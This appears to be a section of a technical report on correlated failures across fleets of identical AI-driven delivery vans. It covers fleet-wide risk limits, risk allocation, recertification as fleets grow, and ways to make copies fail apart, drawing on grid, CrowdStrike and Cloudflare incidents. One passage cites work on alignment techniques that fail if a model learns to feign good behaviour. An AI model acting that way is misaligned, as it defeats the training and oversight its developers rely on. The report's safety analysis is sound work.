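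The bound also overstates the risk from mild shared scenarios. If θ(s) is 0.005 on one day in 1,000, the bound counts the full 1 in 1,000. But ten or more vans would fail on only about 3 per cent of those days, so the true contribution is about 3 in 100,000. Engineers can remove most of this overestimate by using several thresholds to divide θ(s) into bands. They multiply the probability of each band by the binomial probability at the top of the band, then add the results.

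### Constraints to impose and check

For each shared scenario, let y(s) be 1 if the policy may exceed the threshold there, and 0 if it may not. The optimiser then has to satisfy

θ(s) ≤ t + (1 − t)·y(s) for every s, and
Σ P(s)·y(s) ≤ δ − P(Binomial(N, t) ≥ k),

along with the original cap on each van, Σ P(s)·θ(s) ≤ ε. Geng and Xie describe the same device for sampled scenarios, where one yes-or-no variable switches off every constraint in a sample. It suits a fleet because setting y(s) to 1 lifts the threshold for all 1,000 vans at once. The general version needs an arbitrary large constant that can cause numerical trouble, but here 1 − t is large enough because no probability exceeds 1.

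A verifier then has to confirm that θ(s) exceeds t as rarely as the designer intended. Schnitzer, Abate and Parker (2024) developed a suitable method in *Certifiably Robust Policies for Uncertain Parametric Environments*. One of their examples is a drone that must reach its target whatever the day's wind conditions. They fix the policy, sample many environments, and use trial runs to put a lower bound on its performance in each. From these they bound the probability that performance in a new environment will fall below a chosen level. For the vans, an environment is one day's shared circumstances and performance is 1 − θ(s), so the method bounds P(θ(s) > t).

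To bound that probability at 5.5 in 100,000 with 95 per cent confidence, engineers must sample about 54,000 days and find none with θ(s) above 0.002. Showing this for a single day takes at least 1,500 runs without a failure, so the total exceeds 80 million runs, which is feasible only in a simulator. If utilities' records already give P(s), checking θ(s) for each listed scenario takes fewer runs.

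*Scenario-Based Verification of Uncertain Parametric MDPs* (Badings, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2021) uses similar sampling, and the number of samples needed doesn't grow with the size of the model. But it assumes that the drone's operator knows the weather and can pick a strategy to suit it. The method bounds the probability that a safe strategy exists on a given day. That bound would make a van fleet look too safe if the vans can't recognise a scenario in time, or if the installed policy doesn't use the safe strategy.

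### What the limit costs

With only a cap on each van, the optimiser accepted failure in the regional event because this saved 105 euros per van over 1,000 days, compared with 100 for accepting failure in the private hazard. But the regional event makes every van fail on one day in 1,000, about 18 times the 5.5 in 100,000 available for such scenarios. Under the fleet limit, the optimiser must therefore guard against the regional event and accept the private hazard instead. Each van then fails with probability 0.001 every day, safely below t. The saving drops by about 5 per cent, or 5 euros a day for the whole fleet.

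The limit would force the same choice however much money accepting the regional event would save. If it saved 1,000 euros per van, the optimiser would still have to give up 90 per cent of the saving. Designers should therefore run the optimisation with and without the fleet limit, so that whoever chose δ can see how much the limit costs.

### Separate caps for shared and private scenarios

A simpler way to impose the limit is to divide each van's permitted failure probability into two allowances. Of the 100 in 100,000, a designer might reserve 91 for private scenarios and 9 for shared ones. On days without an accepted shared scenario, each van fails with probability 0.00091, so the binomial part is about 1 in 20 million. The bound on ten or more failures is therefore just over 9 in 100,000, within the limit of 10 in 100,000.

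The earlier audit of the van policy found 40 failures in 100,000 in private scenarios and 60 in shared ones, and the shared figure is far over the shared cap. The optimiser would have to guard against both the power cut and the sudden ice, but could then accept private failures up to 91 in 100,000. Each van could still use its whole allowance of 1 in 1,000. An operator who relied only on a limit for each van would have to cut that limit to 1 in a million.

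The shared cap must count how often a scenario occurs, not how often it makes a given van fail. Suppose a power cut occurs on one day in 1,000, and each van fails in it with probability 0.02. This adds only 2 in 100,000 to each van's failure probability, which is less than the cap of 9 in 100,000. But an average of 20 vans fail in each power cut, and ten or more fail in over 99 per cent of them. The power cut therefore counts as 100 in 100,000 against the shared cap, 11 times the limit.

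### Dividing a joint cap among constraints

Control engineers divide an allowance by a standard method called risk allocation, which Ono and Williams introduced in 2008. Suppose a plan must meet N requirements together with probability at least 1 − Δ. By Boole's inequality (the union bound), it does so if each requirement i fails with probability at most δᵢ and the δᵢ add up to no more than Δ. *CENTRY* (2026), a model for continually estimating AI risk, includes the simplest version, which gives equal shares to three components of risk at every future step. Over ten steps, each of the 30 shares is Δ/30. *CENTRY* notes that equal shares are easy to use but may be inefficient. The racing driver, for example, does better by taking most of the risk at the corner than by spreading it evenly.

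More of the allowance goes to waste when violations tend to coincide. Ono and colleagues show that nothing is wasted if no two violations can happen together. If violations are independent and Δ is 1 per cent, the true failure probability is about 0.99 per cent. If they always happen together, it is only Δ/N. Ono and colleagues expect most practical problems to be closer to the case without waste, since hitting one obstacle usually rules out hitting another. That expectation is reasonable for one vehicle, but 1,000 vans can all hit something during the same power cut.

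Suppose an operator caps the probability of any failure in the fleet at 1 per cent per day and gives each van an equal share, 1 in 100,000. If the vans always fail together, the fleet has a failure on only one day in 100,000, so 99.9 per cent of the allowance is unused.

*An analytical safe approximation to joint chance-constrained programming with additive Gaussian noises* (Li, Kolmanovsky and Girard, 2019) divides the risk among independent sources of noise instead of among constraints. This was less conservative than Boole's inequality in the paper's two control examples. Dividing a fleet's risk among shared scenarios instead of among vans follows similar reasoning.

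Another approach is to measure how often failures overlap. Li (2026), in *Post-Hoc Trajectory-Risk Certification for Modular LLM-Based Security Agents*, tested this on language models that first classify network traffic and then identify the type of attack. With a large enough sample, directly measuring how often either stage failed gave a bound 13.7 per cent tighter than Boole's inequality. A certificate that used only each stage's results and their overlap tightened the bound by 0.6 per cent on average.

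With three or more stages, correcting for the overlap of every pair can subtract too much, as in the earlier caregiving robot example. Li proves that it is safe to subtract only enough overlaps to link the stages in a chain. For three stages that always fail together with probability 0.01, this gives 0.03 − 0.02 = 0.01, which is correct.

Li rightly treats positive dependence as an advantage in a pipeline that one bad stage would spoil. In a fleet, however, reducing this waste can be dangerous, because an operator can meet a cap on the probability of any failure by making the vans fail together. An exact cap of 1 per cent would permit a thousand times as much risk per van if all 1,000 failed together, so an optimiser that cuts costs would move their failures into shared scenarios. The cap would still hold if the whole fleet failed at once three or four times a year.

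### A cap on the average of the worst days

The fleet limit has a similar gap because it treats ten failures the same as 1,000. Once the optimiser has used some of the shared allowance on a scenario, protecting any of the vans in that scenario does not help it meet the limit. It can then save money by dropping every precaution that has a cost and letting the whole fleet fail. Under the separate caps, this could happen on up to 9 days in 100,000.

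A constraint on conditional value at risk (CVaR) closes this gap. The designer could require the average number of failures on the worst 1 in 10,000 days to stay below ten. This implies the fleet limit, because if ten or more vans failed on one day in 10,000, the average over those days would be at least ten. Each additional failure on those days also raises the average. With an average of one private failure a day, a scenario that stops all 1,000 vans could therefore occur on only about 3 days in 10 million.

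CVaR is also often easier to optimise. If the loss is a convex function of the decision, the sample-based version needs no yes-or-no variables. But Geng and Xie caution that this version may fail to guarantee the original limit, and that nobody knew exactly how many samples would be enough. For example, a sample of a million days would have about a 73 per cent chance of missing the scenario that stops all 1,000 vans, and the estimated CVaR would then be far too low.

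### Scenarios in the wrong class or missing

All these constraints depend on the list of shared scenarios. Suppose an engineer mistakenly classes the regional event as private. The optimiser then accepts the risk to save 105 euros, and the verifier calculates that ten or more vans will fail on about one day in 10 million, when the true figure is one day in 1,000.

Counting how often vans meet the hazard is a better way to catch this mistake than waiting for failures, because the event probably won't happen in the first year. If the hazard were private, about one of the 1,000 vans would meet it each day, and the chance of ten days without an encounter would be about 1 in 22,000. Two weeks without an encounter would therefore be strong evidence that either the hazard's class or its estimated rate is wrong.

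A scenario missing from the world model is harder to detect, because there is no prediction about it to check. Suppose the model omits the loss of satellite positioning, which happens on one day in 5,000 and makes every van fail. This raises each van's failure probability only from 100 to 120 in 100,000, but it raises the bound on the probability of ten or more failures from about 9 to 29 in 100,000, nearly three times the limit.

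Engineers are most likely to notice such a scenario early by seeing a smaller version of it, such as a loss of positioning in one district. If independent failures average one a day, six or more on the same day should happen only about once in five years. Engineers should look for a shared cause on any such day, even if the operator coped easily. Designers can also leave some of the shared allowance unused for scenarios nobody has thought of, although they have no reliable way to calculate how much.

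### Recertify when the fleet grows

A certificate for each van doesn't depend on how many vans there are, but a fleet limit does. The table keeps the two caps at 91 and 9 in 100,000 and the threshold at ten failures:

| Vans | Probability of ten or more private failures in a day | Fleet limit of 10 in 100,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | about 1 in 20 million | Met |
| 2,000 | about 2 in 100,000 | Slightly exceeded, at 11 in 100,000 |
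| 3,000 | about 54 in 100,000 | Exceeded about sixfold |
| 5,000 | about 1.8 in 100 | Exceeded about 180-fold |

The proof no longer holds at about 1,800 vans, even though the policy is unchanged and every van still meets its own limit. The certificate should therefore include a maximum fleet size, which the operator should compare with the number of vans in service before adding more.

Extra recovery capacity can restore the limit. With 5,000 vans, the operator would need to handle 16 failures at once instead of nine. Capacity can grow more slowly than the fleet because private failures average out. But accepted shared scenarios would remain just as likely, and would stop 5,000 vans instead of 1,000.

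Real operators also have to revisit rules they set for smaller fleets, as Waymo said it was doing with its confirmation requests after the San Francisco blackout. Aviation offers a model for reassessing risk during operation. Whenever a safety issue arises among transport aircraft in service, the US Federal Aviation Administration calculates the risk using the method in its *TARAM Handbook*. The National Academies' *Overview of TARAM* gives accidents and incidents as examples of triggers for this process. For AI fleets, growth should be a trigger too, because a fleet can outgrow its limit before anything goes wrong.

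### Who adds up the risk across operators

Suppose ten operators each run 1,000 vans in the same city, and each meets the fleet limit. If they all use the same policy with the same settings, they accept the same shared scenarios. The probability of a mass failure stays at 9 in 100,000, but the failure stops all 10,000 vans. If each operator has tuned the policy and accepts a different scenario, 1,000 vans may fail together on up to 90 days in 100,000.

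A milder scenario could overwhelm the city without any operator noticing a problem. On a day when θ(s) is 0.005, each operator expects five failures and has about a 97 per cent chance of fewer than ten. But the city has about 50 stalled vans, and the 12 recovery crews in the earlier example can clear only 36. Each operator may have counted the same 12 crews when choosing its k.

*Fair Risk Optimization of Distributed Systems* (2025) points out that the risks of separate units don't simply add up to the risk of the whole system, and that confidential or proprietary data make the total harder to assess. A city could use Boole's inequality to give each of the ten operators a tenth of its allowance for mass failures. This would be safe for accepted shared scenarios that each stop many vans, but ten times stricter than necessary if all the operators accept the same scenarios. It would still miss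 the mild scenario, because no single operator has a mass failure on that day.

Someone therefore has to keep track of the total. The developer that supplies the policy is well placed to do this if it knows how many copies are running and which version each one uses. Otherwise, a regulator could require each operator to report its fleet size, software version, daily failures, and θ(s) for each shared scenario, including those it considers harmless. Operators wouldn't have to disclose how much money each accepted failure saves. Adding up the daily failures would reveal the 50 stalled vans, and comparing the scenario lists could reveal the risk before the vans stalled.

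## Make copies fail apart and contain shared failures

An operator who can't make a policy safe in every shared scenario can still make the copies behave differently, or limit the damage when they fail together. Some of these remedies make a very large failure less likely but a moderate one more likely, so whether they help depends on k.

### Give copies different settings

Rules introduced in 2005 and 2006 required solar systems on Germany's low-voltage network to switch off immediately if the grid's frequency rose from its normal 50 Hz to 50.2 Hz. According to *Dispersed Generation Impact on CE Region Security* (2014), a study by ENTSO-E, the association of European grid operators, such cut-offs protect people by preventing a section of the network from staying live after it loses its connection to the main grid.

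A frequency above 50 Hz means that generators are supplying more power than customers are using, so one solar installation does no harm by switching off. But by mid-2012 Germany had about 31 GW of solar capacity, and Michael Döring, of the consulting firm Ecofys, wrote that up to 14 GW could switch off at once in the worst case. *Grid-related ancillary services*, from Germany's economics ministry (BMWi), gives a figure of about 9 GW. The European grid was designed to withstand a sudden loss of 3 GW, the output of two nuclear units that share a connection. The frequency in Germany had already reached 50.2 Hz in 2003 and 2006, when the country had far less solar power.

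ENTSO-E simulated such an event assuming that Germany and Italy had already completed their planned refits. In the simulation, the frequency was already at 50.1 Hz when the grid lost 2 GW of demand, which pushed it to 50.2 Hz. More than 6 GW of small generators, mostly solar, then switched off. This turned the surplus into a shortage, and within seconds the frequency fell to 49.5 Hz. At that frequency, more than 5 GW of other generators were also set to switch off, and the fall stopped only when customers were disconnected.

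Network operators and the solar industry proposed two remedies in *Study on the 50.2Hz Problem* (2011). About a third of the systems would reduce their output gradually as the frequency rose. The rest would still switch off, but at different frequencies. If 9 GW is spread evenly over nine thresholds, each threshold disconnects 1 GW. The first two thresholds would then remove a surplus of 2 GW, and the other 7 GW would stay connected.

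The study marked about 315,000 systems for refitting, with a total capacity of about 9 GW, and estimated the cost at 65 to 175 million euros, or roughly 200 to 560 euros per system. Döring puts the number of systems at about 400,000. Most systems needed a site visit, so installers could refit only 8,500 to 11,000 a month. By August 2014 they had refitted 200,000, according to pv magazine's *Germany retrofits 200000 PV installations to meet 50 Hz requirement* (2014). Varying the settings at installation would presumably have cost very little.

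The remedy seems to have worked. Clean Energy Wire's *Solar power poses no risk to German grid stability* quotes a grid specialist on how inverters now reduce their output as the frequency rises, and reports that this has already helped to stabilise the grid. But fixing one shared threshold does not fix others. BMWi describes a later study that found 27 GW of German wind, biomass and other plants would shut down at 49.5 Hz.

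Giving copies different settings works well when they react to a quantity that rises gradually and each reaction relieves the pressure on the rest. For example, if some delivery vans waiting for remote staff give up and park after two minutes, others after four and others after six, the first to park shorten the queue for the rest. It is less useful when each reaction provokes more, as happened when data centres in Virginia disconnected and raised the voltage for their neighbours. It does not help against a fault that makes a van fail at any setting.

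### Let each copy choose at random

Suppose that on one day in ten, all 1,000 vans face the same scenario, and that a van fails if it skips the precaution. If every van skips the precaution in the same few scenarios, which have a total probability of 1 in 1,000 per day, the whole fleet fails on the days they occur.

Alternatively, each van could independently skip the precaution with probability 0.01 whenever a shared scenario occurs. Its daily failure probability is 0.1 × 0.01, which is still 1 in 1,000, so ε doesn't change. But on a day with a shared scenario, the number of failures follows a binomial distribution with a mean of 10.

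| Days in 10,000 with | Every van makes the same choice | Each van chooses independently |
|---|---|---|
| At least 1 failure | 10 | about 1,000 |
| At least 10 failures | 10 | about 540 |
| At least 19 failures | 10 | about 7 |
| At least 37 failures | 10 | practically none |
| 1,000 failures | 10 | practically none |

Random choice prevents the loss of the whole fleet, but it raises the probability of ten or more failures from 0.001 to about 0.05. This tradeoff is excellent for an operator whose crews can clear 36 vans. If half the crews are stuck in traffic and the rest can clear only 18, random choice barely helps. If the limit is ten failures, it makes reaching that limit 54 times as likely.

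An operator can do better than random choice by assigning which vans skip the precaution. If exactly ten vans skip it in each shared scenario, the fleet never has more than ten failures from this source. If the threshold is 11 failures, the probability of reaching it falls from about 0.04 under random choice to zero. If the threshold is ten, the probability rises to 0.1, the highest that the individual limits allow.

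Both methods cost money, because the optimiser had picked the scenarios where skipping a precaution saves the most. If those save 400 euros per failure and the average shared scenario saves 150, spreading the risk over all the shared scenarios costs 250 euros per failure, or about 250 euros a day for this fleet. The vans must also draw their random numbers separately. A policy can randomise only between responses it has, so it can't randomise in a scenario it doesn't recognise.

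### Train more than one model

Running different models helps against weaknesses that nobody chose to accept, but the measured gains are modest. In coding tests by Nogueira and colleagues, for example, mixing models increased the benefit of voting, but the benefit was still less than half of what it would be if the models failed independently. An operator who adds a second model and assumes full independence would therefore greatly overestimate the benefit.

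How much a second model helps depends on what causes the errors. Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold (2026), in *Monoculture Robust Learning*, separate errors due to the training data from errors due to the random seed, the number that determines the random choices made in training. If models trained with most seeds would give the right answer, retraining on the same data with new seeds makes it unlikely that every model is wrong. New seeds help little with a rare case if the data contain no example of it.

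They prove a bound for learners whose answers are stable. Let q be the probability that one trained model gets a particular input wrong, with q below 1/2. Let r be the most by which fresh data can matter, measured as the probability that the answer to any given input changes when the seed stays the same. For at least a fraction 1 − √r of possible training sets, k models trained on the same data are then all wrong with probability at most

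(2q + √r)^k.

With q = 0.1 and r = 0.0001, the probability that all five models are wrong is at most 0.0004 for at least 99 per cent of training sets. This bound isn't guaranteed for the rest, however many seeds the developer tries.

Separate training data can help. Cohen and colleagues suggest that if joint failure would be catastrophic, two weaker models trained on separate halves of a dataset may be better than one stronger model. But they measure the probability that every model fails, which suits backups better than fleets. Suppose a developer has 1,000 days of driving data, power cuts occur on one day in 1,000, and a model fails in power cuts if it never saw one in training. A single model trained on all the data has a 37 per cent chance of this weakness. If the developer trains two models on 500 days each, the chance that both have it is still 37 per cent, because this happens only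 if the full dataset contains no power cuts. But the chance that at least one has it rises to about 84 per cent. If each model runs half the vans, a power cut is more than twice as likely to stop 500 vans or more.

More data would help in either case. With about 6,900 days of driving, the chance that the dataset contains no power cut would fall to 1 in 1,000. Simulating power cuts would be quicker, if the simulator represents them well.

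### Layer techniques with different weaknesses

Developers can also apply several safety techniques to every copy. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* gives an example with ten techniques that each fail with probability 0.1. The probability that all ten fail is 1 in 10 billion if the failures are independent, and 0.1 if the techniques always fail together.

A small shared weakness can remove most of the benefit. Suppose that 0.01 of each technique's 0.1 failure probability comes from a condition that defeats every technique, and that they otherwise fail independently. Two techniques then both fail with probability about 0.018, and three all fail with probability about 0.011. Adding the other seven can't bring the probability that all of them fail below 0.01.

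Dung and Mai compared seven techniques against seven conditions that could defeat them. Three of the cheapest to apply are training a model on human feedback, training it on feedback from another AI, and training it under the supervision of a weaker model. All three would be vulnerable if a model learned early on to feign good behaviour, or if judging an answer were not much easier than producing one. In their table, every condition that defeats training on human feedback also defeats the other two. By contrast, debate between two AIs and direct changes to a model's internal representations share only one weakness, which is that the model may generalise dangerously from its training.

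Dung and Mai base the comparison on judgement and call it exploratory. Their advice to favour techniques with different weaknesses, even if they are less reliable, follows from the arithmetic. In the example, adding a third technique that shares the others' weakness lowers the failure probability from 0.018 to 0.011. Adding one that fails three times as often, but independently of the others, lowers it to about 0.005.

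### Release updates in stages

On 19 July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent its customers a faulty update that crashed their Windows computers. Microsoft estimated in *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024) that the update affected 8.5 million devices. These were less than 1 per cent of all Windows machines, but many belonged to organisations that run critical services.

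The update contained rules for spotting attacks. According to CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024), the definition file for these rules listed 21 inputs, but the software on customers' machines supplied only 20. Nobody noticed for months because every earlier rule accepted anything in the 21st position, so the software never had to read it. One of the new rules required a particular value there. The program that checked the update was written as if all 21 inputs existed, so it approved the update. On customers' machines, the software read past the end of the list and crashed Windows.

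CrowdStrike released its main software in stages and let customers stay one or two versions behind, but its *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024) explains that detection rules went out separately, without those stages. A customer who had stayed a version behind was still exposed if that version was 7.11 or later. The company withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but this didn't repair machines that had already crashed. It took until 29 July for about 99 per cent of the usual number of machines to be online again.

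CrowdStrike now sends new rules to a small test group first, then expands the release ring by ring. It collects data at each step before continuing, and reverses the update if problems appear. The July fault would have been easy to catch this way because it crashed machines almost immediately. If the first ring had contained 1 per cent of the affected machines, only about 85,000 would have crashed.

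Staged release is much worse at catching faults that need a rare trigger. Suppose an operator tries new driving software on 10 vans for 10 days. If the software makes each van fail independently with probability 0.01 per day, the trial has a 63 per cent chance of revealing the fault. If the software fails only in a power cut that occurs on one day in 1,000, the chance is 1 per cent. Operators have to find such faults before release, using paired tests in simulated shared scenarios.

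Staging must also cover everything that can change a copy's behaviour, including maps, thresholds and data files. The internet company Cloudflare had two failures in late 2025 that began with such changes (Cloudflare, 2025). On 18 November, a bad data file for a machine-learning classifier that detects bots started a failure that lasted about two hours and ten minutes. On 5 December, a change to a control setting started a failure that affected 28 per cent of the applications behind Cloudflare's network for about 25 minutes.

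According to Cloudflare's *Code Orange*, most configuration changes now spread gradually, and the system reverses them automatically if monitoring detects trouble. If a machine can't read new data, it keeps using the last version that worked. Some services also run as separate copies for different groups of customers, and customers on free plans receive changes first. Cloudflare expects that the November fault would now affect only a small percentage of traffic. This is plausible because the fault was noticeable at once.

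The main drawback of releasing updates in stages is delay. CrowdStrike sends out detection rules quickly because attackers move quickly, and machines in the last ring go longer without protection. Vans in the last ring would likewise wait longer for an urgent safety repair. An operator could set a shorter waiting time for urgent repairs but should still have one, because a hurried repair is more likely to contain a new fault.

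### Limit exposure and keep spare capacity

An operator can also cap how many copies the same trigger can reach, much as ERCOT may restrict groups of large sites in Texas. ENTSO-E calculated that the European grid could tolerate at most 4,500 MW of generation switching off at 50.2 Hz, more than the usual 3,000 MW because the grid would start with a surplus. It then divided this limit among countries in proportion to the capacity each had at risk before any refits, so that refitting early would not reduce a country's share. Germany's share was 3,161 MW and France's was 477 MW.

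For the vans, the cap would naturally apply to each district that a single power cut can black out. If on average half the vans in a district fail during a power cut and crews can clear 36, then with a cap of 70 vans the crews would be overwhelmed in more than a third of power cuts. With a cap of 50, they would be overwhelmed in about one in 2,000. The operator would lose business in busy districts because of the cap, and the cap wouldn't protect against a cause that crosses district boundaries, such as a faulty map.

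The alternative is to have enough support for the worst case. In the earlier example, a regional power cut produced 180 requests a minute for 20 remote staff who could answer 40. Answering them all would take at least 90 staff, most of whom would have nothing to do on an ordinary day. Ten cities with separate power grids could share a reserve of 70 more staff. If each city has a power cut on one day in 1,000, independently of the others, two or more would need the reserve on the same day about 4.5 days in 100,000. But if a software release made vans in all ten cities request help on the same afternoon, the reserve would cover only a tenth of the extra need.

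Support also has to keep working during the failure. Cloudflare's engineers used the company's own products to control access to their tools, so a network failure could lock them out of the systems they needed to fix it. Cloudflare has since built backup access for 18 important services, and more than 200 staff practised using it in April 2026.

### Detect clusters without stopping the whole fleet

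A daily count of failures can reveal a shared cause, but often too late to contain it. Suppose independent failures average one a day, spread evenly over 24 hours. Two would occur within ten minutes about once every five months, and three about once every 110 years, so an alarm triggered by three failures within ten minutes would rarely be false. If the vans drive only eight hours a day and still average one failure a day, false alarms would come about once every 13 years, so the threshold should reflect the traffic at each hour.

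The alarm should also compare what the failed vans have in common, such as their district, software version and map. Three failures among ten vans with a new release are much more informative than three scattered across the fleet. The alarm should count missing reports too, because a crashed machine may be unable to report the crash. CrowdStrike tracked the recovery by comparing the number of connected machines with the number a week earlier. The two normally differ by about 1 per cent.

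If stopped vans block junctions, an alarm that automatically stops every van would cause 1,000 simultaneous failures. A false alarm once every 110 years has a probability of about 2.4 in 100,000 per day. If the fleet limit allows ten or more failures on only one day in 100,000, false alarms alone would break it. The solar cut-off at 50.2 Hz and the rule that left Waymo's cars waiting at dark junctions were also safety measures that could stop many units at once.

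The first automatic response, such as halting a software release or refusing new trips, should do little harm if the alarm is false. Vans that must stop should leave the road first, and if they can't, the operator can stop them in groups small enough for the crews to handle. Stopping every van at once may still be right for a fault that might kill someone within minutes, but whoever sets the rule should compare in advance the harm from the fault with the harm from the stop.

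Restarting needs similar care, because vans that all restart together could overwhelm the remote staff a second time. ENTSO-E recommends that small generators reconnect only after the grid frequency has been stable for one to five minutes, and then increase their output by no more than 20 per cent of maximum per minute.

### The case for identical copies

Identical copies have advantages. When engineers find a fault, one correction repairs the whole fleet, as when Waymo updated all its driverless cars for construction zones within two weeks. Germany's solar refit, by contrast, took years, partly because it involved many network operators, owners, installers and manufacturers. Operators also learn quickly how a policy behaves when 1,000 vans run it. If the vans were split evenly among ten policies, each policy would have a tenth of the data.

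Running only the best policy may also be safer than running a mixture. Suppose policy A fails in a shared scenario on one day in 1,000, and policy B fails in a different scenario on five days in 1,000. If every van runs A, all 1,000 fail on one day in 1,000. If half run B instead, 500 vans fail on six days in 1,000, and the average number of failures triples. Even if the loss is K², so that large failures count heavily, the expected daily loss is 1,500 for the mixture and 1,000 for A alone. With that loss, the mixture would be better only if B failed on fewer than three days in 1,000.

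Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, defend using one algorithm for every decision of a certain type. Their main example is hiring, where critics fear that a shared algorithm will shut the same people out of every job. They answer that if 90 firms each hire one of 100 candidates, ten are left without a job whether or not the firms use the same algorithm. Once one firm hires the top candidate, the next firm has to choose someone else.

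This argument doesn't carry over to physical harm. In the hiring example, exactly ten people miss out each time, whereas in a fleet only the average number of failures is fixed, so a thousand crashes can happen on one day. One van's decision also doesn't change what the others can do. If a policy fails to recognise wheelchair users, it endangers them at every crossing. Hedden and Raghavan accept that the argument depends on a limited number of places. They concede that a shared ranking could exclude more people from film awards, since every jury can choose the same actor, and they leave medicine and criminal justice to future work.

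They also argue that competition limits the damage, because a firm can gain by finding good candidates whom the shared algorithm overlooks. A van operator has no similar incentive, because it gains little by failing on a different day from its competitors, and other people bear much of the harm from a mass failure.

Their point about detection applies better here. If one algorithm makes every decision, investigators can trace a bad pattern directly to it, whereas with many algorithms the outcome depends on how they interact. The same is true of a fleet, but by the time a pattern appears, every van already has the fault.

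Hedden and Raghavan consider lack of exploration perhaps the most compelling objection to using a single algorithm. In their simulations, groups that each learned only from their own experience were more likely to discover the better of two options than one group that shared everything. A fleet has the same problem if its policy is always to park during a power cut, because nobody learns whether driving slowly would be safer. Trying another response on a few vans would provide evidence, but the first trials should take place in a simulator when a mistake can injure someone.

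The most useful part of their defence is the suggestion to combine several algorithms into one. They simulated firms choosing among 1,000 candidates using imperfect estimates. The firms made the best hires when they all used the average of the estimates, worse hires when each used its own estimate, and the worst when they all used the same single estimate.

For vans, this would mean running several policies in each vehicle instead of different policies in different vehicles. Suppose three policies each fail in a different shared scenario on one day in 1,000. If a third of the vans run each policy, about 333 vans fail on three days in 1,000. If every van runs all three and follows the majority, none fail, because two policies are always right. The vote has to be between complete manoeuvres, because averaging a left swerve with a right swerve would steer the van straight into the obstacle.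 Running all three policies also takes roughly three times the computing. If at least two of them fail in the same way in the same scenario, the vote would be wrong in every van at once.
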